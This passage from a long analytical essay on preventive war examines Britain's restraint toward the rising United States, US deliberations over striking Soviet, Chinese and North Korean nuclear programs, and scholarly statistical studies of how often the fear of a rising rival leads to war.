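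Britain took the risk that Pericles had warned the Athenians about, that one concession would lead to a bigger demand. The United States made three major demands in eight years, but it never demanded Canada, so Britain never had to decide whether to fight for Canada. The concessions also did not remove the commitment problem. The United States kept its new strength, and in 1956 it helped force Britain out of Suez. British leaders around 1900 accepted that kind of risk from the United States partly because they did not expect it to be an enemy.

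### Did kinship keep the peace?

*How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace* (Owen, 1994) argues that liberal democracies avoid war with states they recognize as liberal. By 1895 Britain had given many more men the vote and the United States had abolished slavery, so liberals in each country had come to trust the other. During the Venezuela crisis, British newspapers reacted with horror to the idea of war. Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* collected similar messages from prominent Britons and printed them on its front page on Christmas Day. Many people also believed in a special bond between "Anglo-Saxon" peoples. As late as 1911, *The Spectator* wrote that a war between the two countries would be a civil war.

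These attitudes did not stop Cleveland from threatening Britain, and Owen acknowledges that much of the American public wanted war at first. He also notes that he developed his theory partly from this crisis, so the crisis can illustrate the theory but not test it. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* attributes the American victories in the disputes over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska to power and strategic advantage. On that account, the idea of a shared community made Britain more willing to give way and less resentful afterward.

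Britain's treatment of Japan also suggests that kinship was not essential. Japan was another rising naval power, but it had no ties of language or ancestry with Britain and was much less democratic. Britain allied with it because the two fleets together could match those of France and Russia in East Asia. But the United States offered Britain no such help, so trust may have mattered more in the American case.

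Charles Kupchan, another political scientist, combines the two explanations in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), arguing that strategic pressure caused Britain's first concessions, and that American restraint and a new story of kinship then turned them into a lasting friendship. This sequence fits the evidence better than Layne's or Owen's explanation alone. Kori Schake, in *Safe Passage* (2017), puts more weight on similarity. She argues that Britain was becoming more democratic as the United States was becoming an imperial power, and each came to see the other as unlike the rest of the world. If she is right, other rivals will find the peaceful outcome hard to repeat. RAND's *Book Review* (2018) of Schake's work likewise calls that outcome an aberration, but also credits prudent decisions.

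Trade is the weakest explanation. The United States was a major supplier and customer, but American competition also alarmed British manufacturers. A British government report in 1888 found that American exports had grown by 35 percent in about eight years and British exports by only 8 percent. Britain also traded heavily with Germany, yet the two countries went to war in 1914.

### The American Civil War

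Britain had a much better opportunity to weaken the United States during the Civil War. In November 1861 a Union warship stopped a British mail ship, the *Trent*, and seized two envoys of the Confederacy, the breakaway Southern states. Britain demanded their release and sent about 11,000 soldiers to Canada. President Abraham Lincoln's government, already fighting for its survival, gave the men up. Owen accepts that it did so because it could not risk a war with Britain, and that liberal sympathy had little to do with it.

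The following summer, while the Union was struggling to defeat the South, Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister, and Lord John Russell, the foreign secretary, planned to offer mediation. *Russell's Mediation Plan* dates their decision to early August 1862. They knew the Union would probably refuse, and an offer backed by force could easily lead to war. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War*, the American secretary of state had warned Britain and France that recognizing the Confederacy would mean war.

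A successful intervention might have divided the United States permanently, limiting its future power more than any war Britain could have fought in the 1890s. Some people in Britain saw this, including William Lindsay, a member of Parliament who wanted to break up the Union because it was "too great a Power." But the main supporters of intervention in the cabinet had other reasons. Russell and William Gladstone, the finance minister, wanted to stop the slaughter, according to The American Interest's *As Others Saw Us* (2011). They also wanted to end the Union's blockade of Southern ports. Britain had been buying three-fourths of its cotton from the South, as EDSITEment's *Diplomatic Education* notes, and textile workers were suffering.

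Most British leaders also thought the United States was already breaking up. Palmerston had expected this even before the Civil War. The Fortnightly Review's *How It Struck a Contemporary* recalls that the North's cause looked hopeless to the most expert observers in 1862. Since British leaders expected their rival to split without their intervention, they had little reason to fight a preventive war when it would have been most effective.

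Palmerston turned against intervention in late October 1862. Owen mainly credits Lincoln's preliminary Emancipation Proclamation, issued in September, which promised freedom to slaves in the rebel states. Palmerston did tell Russell that slavery had become the "great difficulty" in proposing peace terms. But the large antislavery rallies that Owen describes took place at the end of 1862 and in 1863, so they cannot explain his decision.

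Palmerston also had military and diplomatic reasons to hold back. The South had suffered recent setbacks, and his war secretary, George Cornewall Lewis, doubted that the European powers could force the Union to accept terms. Military Wiki's *Britain in the American Civil War* adds that Palmerston was preoccupied with the ambitions of Napoleon III in France and the rise of Bismarck in Prussia. These reasons probably mattered at least as much as public opinion that fall, though it made intervention much harder afterward.

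### Rejected, or hardly considered?

In the British documents that Walker quotes from the 1880s to 1905, officials discuss how to defend Canada, how many ships to build and whether Britain could win if war came. None proposes attacking the United States to stop its growth. Ministers considered an arms race but rejected it. On 1 January 1896 Lord Dufferin, a former governor-general of Canada, urged Queen Victoria to make the navy strong enough to face three rivals instead of two. The idea made little headway because of the expense.

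Scholars disagree about how well Britain's leaders understood their country's decline. Kupchan thinks political elites were fairly quick to recognize such changes and adapt to them. Aaron Friedberg, in *The Weary Titan* (1988), describes a more fragmented government in which each department measured British power in its own way. The dispute between the army and navy over Canada supports Friedberg's view. The Admiralty had largely given up on fighting the United States by 1901, but the army still considered itself responsible for defending Canada, and the two argued about it for several more years. A government this divided would have struggled to weigh a preventive war, even if someone had suggested one.

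Britain also had very little time in which such a war might have looked both necessary and winnable. In 1889 the army and navy thought their existing garrisons in North America were sufficient, provided the US fleet did not grow. Little more than a decade later, the Admiralty believed it could match the Americans in their own waters only by endangering Britain elsewhere. Even in the early 1890s, sinking the few American battleships would have gained Britain only a few years, because the industry already building their replacements would have survived.

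## Why did the United States not attack the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean nuclear programs?

American leaders discussed attacking three rivals that were building nuclear weapons: the Soviet Union in the first decade of the Cold War, China between 1961 and 1964, and North Korea in 1994. They did not attack any of them, and all three countries built nuclear arsenals.

### The Soviet Union, 1945–54

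Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought it should use this monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if the Soviets refused. In a talk at Westminster School in London in 1948, he said that the West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb, fight afterward, or submit. In the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported a preventive war. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that he had, and that he did not repent of it. He said he had denied it because he had forgotten his earlier statements. He also said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but admitted that nobody can make such a threat without being ready to carry it out.

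The American military doubted that it could quickly win a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe.

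The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Officials then began to worry about the size of the Soviet arsenal. In the spring of 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy, warned that a disastrous situation might arise in 1954. It assumed that about half of the Soviet bombers would hit their targets, so it treated 200 bombs as the critical stockpile, according to the text in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

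NSC 68, a 1950 review of U.S. policy, considered war as one of four options. It called one argument for war powerful, that democracies might not mobilize fully without one. But it expected an atomic attack to leave the Soviet government in control and able to occupy most of Europe and Asia. It also said that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that a stable peace would be hard to build afterward. It ruled out any attack except a preemptive one to forestall a Soviet blow already on its way, and instead recommended a rapid military buildup to delay the date of greatest danger.

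Some officials still argued for war in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Harry Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators."

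President Dwight Eisenhower was less certain in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The following spring, a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested considering a deliberate war before the Soviet arsenal grew too large. Eisenhower rejected the idea. He asked a group of officers what they would do after winning, with a ruined country from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By early 1955, official policy explicitly ruled out preventive war.

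### China, 1961–64

Mao Zedong authorized China's nuclear program in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. One of President John F. Kennedy's advisers recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions of an attack as just talk. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified records to show that the planning went much further.

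In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, including a blockade, sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists who governed Taiwan, conventional air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought it was unrealistic for the United States to act alone. Even if force made China sign a treaty, they saw no guarantee that China would keep it, which is a version of the commitment problem. They believed that Soviet cooperation might decide whether China escalated or gave in.

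Kennedy therefore turned to Moscow. He was willing to consider dropping a planned NATO nuclear force, which the Soviets disliked because it would include West Germany. In July 1963 he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He had quarreled bitterly with China, but he could hardly join the United States in attacking another communist country. He also predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained."

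In September the son of Taiwan's leader proposed a commando raid with American help. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

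Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, questioned whether the threat justified a war. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. He expected China to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks. He therefore expected a much smaller shift in power than Kennedy did.

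In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department completed a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear facilities. He saw benefits in an attack, since destroying the program would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb. But he estimated that it would delay China by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that the United States might not know where all the targets were.

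Johnson was more right about the targets than he knew. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook part of the Baotou site for a reactor that produced it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson described that plant as unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but it had produced uranium of the required quality in January. Baotou was the one site he thought a team of saboteurs could conceivably destroy, but even a successful raid there would have left the Lanzhou plant running.

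On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's chief advisers decided it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. The president agreed. They remained willing to attack if a wider war with China began, and Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more. The ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on October 16.

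The president was then running for reelection as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think nobody can establish how much the election mattered. The Soviet refusal probably mattered more, because American officials had treated Soviet help as the condition for acting.

After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, much as American officials had approached the Soviet Union five years earlier. American officials made clear that they did not want one. Fuhrmann counts this as a serious plan to attack a country that already had nuclear weapons, but it may have been a bluff to make China negotiate. China agreed to border talks that fall, so the Soviet Union got at least part of what it wanted without attacking.

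### North Korea, 1994

In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defense secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. His planners were confident they could do so without spreading radiation.

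They were much less confident about what would happen next. Seoul, South Korea's capital, lies about 30 miles from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, commanders told President Bill Clinton that a full war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, thought such a war might kill a million people. North Korea would probably have lost, so it had reason not to start a war over a strike on a single site, but Clinton could not be sure it would hold back.

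Perry said later that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's nuclear program. On June 16, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements, former president Jimmy Carter called from North Korea to report its offer to freeze the program. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, North Korea shut down the reactor and its plutonium plant. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making weapons.

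The 1994 Agreed Framework was another bargain over power, and it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. The Belfer Center cites it as evidence that engagement contains such states better than isolation does. But the agreement froze the known plant without ending North Korea's interest in a weapon. It broke down after 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

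### Retaliation, doubtful gains and alternatives

American allies would have suffered much of the retaliation for an attack on any of the three programs. Soviet troops could have occupied Western Europe, China could have attacked Taiwan, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. Iraq could not threaten anything comparable in 2003. Fuhrmann finds that attacks on nuclear programs are more likely when the target is authoritarian and when the two countries have a history of violent conflict. China and North Korea were both authoritarian and had fought the United States in the Korean War, so the threat of retaliation explains American restraint better than a lack of hostility does.

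Fear of retaliation best explains why the United States did not attack North Korea's nuclear program. Officials expected a less severe response from China, and the decision not to strike there probably had more to do with how small and temporary the gain would be. While the United States still had a nuclear monopoly, the Harmon committee doubted that it had enough bombs to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. By the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own.

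The United States could also protect itself by building more weapons, stationing troops abroad and promising to defend its allies. These measures carried some risk of war too, because an alliance that grows quickly can give its opponent a reason to attack before the alliance gets stronger. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) argues that allies can reduce this danger by limiting how strong the alliance becomes or how fast it grows. The officials who drafted NSC 68 knew that a buildup could provoke the Soviet Union but considered it safer than attacking.

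### How much did morality matter?

Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a widely shared belief that preventive war was wrong kept American leaders from choosing it early in the Cold War. Truman's broadcast supports him, as does the moral passage in NSC 68. NSC 68 was secret, so its drafters were not simply trying to look good in public. Marc Trachtenberg replies that preventive thinking was common in Washington long before the invasion of Iraq. Eisenhower's letter and the plans against China support that view.

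In September 1964, the president's advisers rejected an unprovoked American attack but were willing to discuss a joint one with the Soviet Union. A joint attack would still have been preventive, so their main objection seems to have been the risk and political consequences of acting alone, rather than the morality of preventive war. Moral belief probably had more influence in 1950, when it made preventive war hard for officials to defend openly. Even then, NSC 68 gave the military objection first, and that objection might have been enough to rule out an attack.

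### Why wait until a program is nearly finished?

Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), explain why a state willing to attack a nuclear program may still leave it alone for years. The program has to pass through stages, and its progress depends partly on luck. Waiting postpones the losses a war would bring, and the program may stall in the meantime, but each year also brings a risk that the rival will finish its bomb.

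In a simplified example with invented numbers, the rival has a 10 percent chance each year of mastering the first stage, such as enriching uranium, and then a 30 percent chance of mastering the second, such as building a working weapon. It can pass both stages in one year, so a program in the first stage has a 3 percent chance of producing a bomb that year.

Suppose another year of peace is worth 2 units to the watching state, and a rival's bomb would be 30 units worse for it than a war to prevent one. The state should wait as long as the chance of a bomb within the year is below 2 in 30, or about 7 percent. So it tolerates a program it knows is in the first stage and attacks one it knows has reached the second.

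If the watching state gets no news, it becomes more suspicious. After two years it sees a 12 percent chance that the program has reached the second stage, and it still waits. After three years that chance is 16 percent, which raises the risk of a bomb within the year to just above 7 percent, and it attacks. The chance that the program was still in its first stage is then 84 percent. Bas and Coe call an attack in that case a "mistaken" war, though the decision was reasonable given the information available. Good intelligence makes such mistakes rarer, but it can also help the rival get a bomb, because a state that learns a program has stalled will wait longer.

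The theory fits some of the three decisions not to attack better than others. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, an earlier version of the theory, treats the Soviet program as one that succeeded sooner than the United States expected. That describes the intelligence failure well, but American leaders had no plan to attack once the Soviets came close to a bomb. The model also ends with the first bomb, while much of the debate in Washington was about the hundreds that would follow.

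The Chinese case fits the theory's other possible outcome, in which a state that would not attack a nuclear program in its last stage does not attack it earlier either. In mid-September 1964 the head of the CIA expected a Chinese test within 60 days, and the president still chose to do nothing.

Of the three programs, North Korea's fits best, because the crisis came when the country removed the fuel it needed for bombs. In separate work on nuclear agreements, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one. They expect deals made late in a program to be more generous and to depend on a threat of immediate conflict. Perry's strike plan may therefore have helped produce the agreement.

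The theory also has some broader support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that attacks were about three times as likely when estimates put a bomb less than four years away. But Israel bombed Osirak when Iraq was probably much further than that from a weapon. Bas and Coe could reply that the attacker's own estimate is what matters, and that Israel saw the completion of a reactor as a dangerous stage. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a government that wants to attack has reason to describe the danger as close.

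### Did the feared consequences follow?

The Soviet Union never launched the surprise attack that American planners feared, even as its arsenal grew from 3,322 warheads in 1962 to about 45,000 in 1986 (NDU Press, 2016). This is good evidence that deterrence could work against a Soviet Union much stronger than the one that frightened officials in 1950. Waiting was still risky, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could have ended in nuclear war.

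China was about as cautious as Robert Johnson had predicted. On the day of its first nuclear test, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Officials had also feared that other countries would respond by building their own arsenals. Miller finds that only India did, and that U.S. efforts were largely why others did not. Pakistan then built a bomb with Chinese help to match India's.

North Korea's bomb has had the worst consequences of the three so far. The country has built dozens of warheads, as well as missiles that can reach the United States, and it helped Syria build the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Attacking it now would be far more dangerous than in 1994. But North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon or restarted the Korean War, and a strike in 1994 might have caused the war that Clinton's commanders described.

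## How often does the fear of a rising rival lead to war?

The United States in 1964 and Israel in 1981 both feared what a rival would do with its new strength. The United States let China test its first nuclear bomb, but Israel destroyed the reactor it expected Iraq to use to build one. Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war, but this does not establish how much the motive raises the risk.

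Scholars have tried to measure how often states have a motive for preventive war, how often war follows when they do, and how often that motive is among a war's causes. Histories of particular wars help mainly with the last question, because they start from cases in which war broke out. A government watching a rival grow needs to know how often war follows the motive, which can be very different from how often the motive is among the causes of wars.

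Suppose a data set has 10,000 entries, each for one pair of states in one year. War breaks out in 100 of them, and 29 of those wars involve a preventive motive. If the motive is present in 2,900 entries altogether, war follows 1 percent of the time with or without it. If the motive is present in only 580, war follows 5 percent of the time with it and about 0.75 percent of the time without it. The motive is present in 29 percent of wars in both cases, but the risk of war with it may be the same as without it or more than six times as high.

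### How many wars were preventive?

The 29 percent figure comes from *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006), which covers the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 that killed more than 1,000 people in battle. Lindley used databases that record which side made the first major attack and which side wanted to change the status quo, rather than investigating the reasons for each war. He reasoned that a state satisfied with the status quo would normally attack only out of fear.

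| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preventive or preemptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Dissatisfied | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | 2 | Probably |
| Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | 9 | Possibly |
| Dissatisfied | Satisfied | 53 | No |

The 15 clearest cases make up 19 percent of the wars, and adding the 11 uncertain ones raises the share to 33 percent. Lindley chose a figure in between by comparing the attackers' strength. Attackers in the 15 clearest cases had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined capabilities, while dissatisfied states that attacked satisfied ones had 70 percent. Adding the 11 uncertain wars to the clearest cases raised their average only to 48 percent, so he estimated that about eight of the 11 were also preventive or preemptive. The total is then 23 wars, or 29 percent.

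The databases do not record how soon an attacker expected its enemy to strike, so Lindley cannot separate preventive wars from preemptive ones. His rule also has some odd results. It counts the Vietnam War, because the United States attacked a North Vietnam that wanted to change the status quo. It excludes every attack by a dissatisfied state on a satisfied one, even if the attacker also feared decline. Japan in 1941 wanted an empire and wanted to fight before the US Navy grew, but the rule gives each state only one label, so it cannot reflect both motives.

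Lebow (2010), in *The Past and Future of War*, judged the motives for each of 94 wars since 1648 that involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He assigned 107 motives in all. Standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, accounts for 62 and security for only 19. His "security" category includes preemption and wars to preserve territory or a regime as well as prevention, so by his coding preventive wars are at most about a fifth of the total.

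Lebow also finds that dominant powers started 21 wars, none of them against a rising power. How strongly this counts against the idea that leading states attack their challengers depends on how he classifies states. He defines a rising power as a state seeking recognition as a great power. He counts Russia as an established great power from 1721 to 1917, so Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914 does not appear as fear of a rising power. He also leaves out states that are strong only in their own region, such as Israel and Iran.

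Lebow's judgments call for some caution because he made them himself and his own theory treats standing as the main cause of war. He says he favored other motives wherever he could. For 1914 he gave security equal weight with standing, although he thinks standing mattered more. But he assigned most wars a single motive, and a state can fight for its rank and fear decline at the same time, as Sparta may have done. A count of main motives will therefore include fewer preventive wars than a count of every war in which fear of decline played some part. This probably explains much of the gap between Lebow's figure and A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

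### How often does war follow?

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, made the first general statistical test of whether the preventive motive makes war more likely. He defined the motive in measurable terms, counted how often it was present when wars began, and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was common but had no consistent effect.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) finds evidence that fear of a rising rival makes war more likely. Bell and Johnson argue that leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, while most data describe the power it already has. They built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. A state was more likely to start a war against a rival when the rival's forecast chance of winning a future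 war between them was higher. Most rising states could still escape attack, even if their risk was higher.

How studies measure power may explain much of the disagreement. The standard index of national capabilities combines total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending. Levy thinks studies such as Lemke's should use several separate indicators instead. These statistics also miss sudden jumps in power, such as the one from the completion of Russia's railway to the Pacific. Leaders may also focus on only one kind of power. In the mid-1930s, France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about German air power.

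Errors of this kind can hide a real effect. Suppose that the motive is present in 1,000 of 10,000 entries, and that war follows in 5 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Suppose also that an index records the motive in only 400 of the 1,000 entries where it is present, and wrongly records it in 1,800 of the other 9,000. War will then follow in 1.7 percent of the entries where the index records the motive and 1.3 percent of those where it does not, so a motive that makes war five times as likely will appear to raise the risk by only about a third.

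Bell and Johnson's forecasts probably miss sudden shifts as well, since no trend in past data would have predicted the Czech arms deal. Measuring expectations is a more likely reason for their different result than capturing sudden shifts. Lemke may also be right about the slow changes that a broad index records well. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large, rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare, and the bargaining model predicts that states will settle most small or gradual shifts peacefully.

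An average effect can also hide the conditions that make a particular shift dangerous. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) studies one of these, the rising state's ability to borrow. In the first example of the bargaining model, fighting was worth 5.0 to the declining state and waiting was worth at most 1.9. If the rising state could borrow the 3.1 difference against its future gains and pay it to the declining state immediately, the two could avoid war. Lenders are most likely to refuse when the shift is improbable but very large, as with a nuclear program that may fail, because the borrower might never be able to repay.

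The paper extends Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and finds evidence that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely. That fits the model, but lenders may also charge a government more because they expect it to go to war.

### Are unequal rivals more dangerous?

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that the danger of war is greatest when a very strong state faces a weak one that is growing stronger. He adds two assumptions to the bargaining model. The first is that a state loses less when it fights a weak enemy. The second is that leaders who dislike risk are more reluctant to fight when the odds are close to even, because the result is hard to predict. Both assumptions make a strong state willing to fight over a smaller shift in power.

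The effect can be large. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, a state with a 95 percent chance of winning and war costs of 0.05 prefers war if that chance will fall by at least a little more than one percentage point. A state with even odds and war costs of 0.3 prefers war only if its chance will fall by at least about nine points.

Schub tested the argument on states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons. His poster on an earlier version, *Unfair Fights*, lists 113 such cases and 16 shifts between major powers. He put the probability of preventive conflict at 16 percent for a fairly equal pair, such as Egypt and Iraq after 1976, and about 21 points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq after 1987. These are among the most direct estimates of how often an expected shift leads to an attack, and they suggest that most do not. They are probably too high for shifts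 caused by ordinary economic growth, since most of the cases involve nuclear programs. They also cover preventive conflict in general, so they are not rates of full-scale war.

In Lindley's study, states that attacked out of fear were on average slightly weaker than their targets, which seems to contradict Schub's findings. But Lindley looked only at wars, while Schub started from expected shifts in power and checked which ones led to conflict. Schub's design is better for estimating risk. If Schub is right, Lindley should not have treated an attacker's weakness as a sign that its war was preventive.

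*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether equal or unequal pairs of states are more likely to have military disputes, and argues that scholars have forgotten that a state's strength declines with distance. Distance mattered around 1901, when Britain had difficulty matching the American fleet in American waters.

### Which nuclear programs do states consider attacking?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including the plans is useful because it brings in states that had the motive but held back. Fuhrmann describes several in his later survey:

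- Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona during the crisis of 1967.
- The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s, but Washington did not respond positively.
- India considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi once approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute.
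- Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear facilities in 1984.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the target was authoritarian, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. An earlier version of the study emphasizes the attacker's belief that its rival might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war against each other. These findings support Levy rather than Fearon on the importance of expected hostility.

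The study also finds little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states, which is hard to reconcile with some individual decisions. Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta.

The difference may arise because the study counts serious plans to attack as well as attacks. The American plan against North Korea in 1994 and Israel's attack on Osirak are both positive cases. If fear of retaliation stops a government only after it has made a serious plan, the statistics will show no effect. The study is therefore good evidence about which programs governments consider attacking, but weaker evidence about which ones they actually attack.

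### Why preventive wars may last longer

Even if preventive wars are uncommon, they may cause a disproportionate share of the damage from war. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) investigates why a few wars are so much longer and deadlier than the rest, using statistics on two centuries of interstate wars and nine case studies. The cases include the Second World War and the Paraguayan War of 1864–70, which killed a larger proportion of people than any other modern war.

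Weisiger concludes that particularly destructive wars come from mistrust of an opponent's intentions. States that fight to prevent their own decline tend to have ambitious aims, and they hold to those aims even when the fighting goes badly, because a small victory would do little for them if the rival could soon recover. The opponent may see the attack as proof that the attacker is aggressive by nature, and so refuse to negotiate.

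Japan's war with the United States partly fits this description, since it ended only when Japan surrendered. Other preventive wars stayed limited. Japan and Russia negotiated a peace in 1905, and outside pressure stopped the Suez war within days. Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria did not lead to war. Weisiger's evidence covers how wars develop after they begin, so a government cannot use it to estimate how likely a limited strike is to grow into a long war.

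### Which cases are missing from the record?

Statistics on power shifts include only the shifts that took place. They leave out the states that Debs and Monteiro describe in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, which never arm because they expect an attack. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb. Seven give up for fear of an attack, and three go ahead because they expect their rivals to leave them alone. If those three are right, a researcher will find three power shifts and no wars. The shifts will look harmless, although the threat of preventive war stopped the other seven states from arming.

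Leaders' explanations can make preventive war seem more or less common than it was. A government that fought for conquest or prestige may say later that it had to stop a growing danger, as Bethmann Hollweg may have done in 1918. But preventive war has a bad reputation, so leaders with this motive may hide it, as Israel's government did in 1956. Private records from before an attack are better evidence than speeches and memoirs, though they too may reflect what officials wanted their colleagues to believe.

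Well-known wars also receive too much weight. Historians have studied July 1914 far more closely than the winter of 1887, when German generals asked for a war with Russia and did not get one. If Weisiger is right that preventive wars tend to be unusually destructive, they will also be unusually famous, and lists such as Allison's will include too many of them. The hardest cases to find are those in which nobody proposed an attack. British officials around 1900 left no rejected plan for a preventive war against the United States, so a researcher looking for such plans would miss one of the largest power shifts of the period.

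### What separated attacks from restraint?

The table compares ten attacks with eight cases in which a state held back. The ratings are rough judgments about what the main decision-makers believed at the time, rightly or wrongly. The alternatives in "Alternatives looked poor" include negotiation, deterrence, arming and finding allies. "Retaliation" includes the wider war that an attack might start.

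| Case | Result | Sudden shift expected | Hostility expected | Alternatives looked poor | Attack looked feasible | Retaliation looked tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta and Athens, 431 BC | War | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Japan and Russia, 1904 | War | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | War | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | War | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
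| Israel and Egypt, 1956 | War | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | War | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | War | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| United States, Israel and Iran, February 2026 | War | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
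| Germany and Russia, 1887 | Restraint | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Britain and the United States, 1895–1905 | Restraint | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Restraint | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Israel and Egypt, late 1955 | Restraint | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Restraint | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
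| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Restraint | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United States and Syria, 2007 | Restraint | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Israel and Iran, 2010–12 | Restraint | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |

The table cannot give the probability of war, because most of the cases are famous and anyone rating them knows how they ended. It is more useful for showing which conditions the attacks and the cases of restraint had in common.

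All ten attackers expected hostility, but so did five of the eight states that held back. Expecting hostility may be close to necessary for an attack, but it does not explain why some hostile rivals fight and others do not. Expecting a sudden shift distinguishes the attackers only a little better. Seven of the ten plainly expected one, as did four of the eight others.

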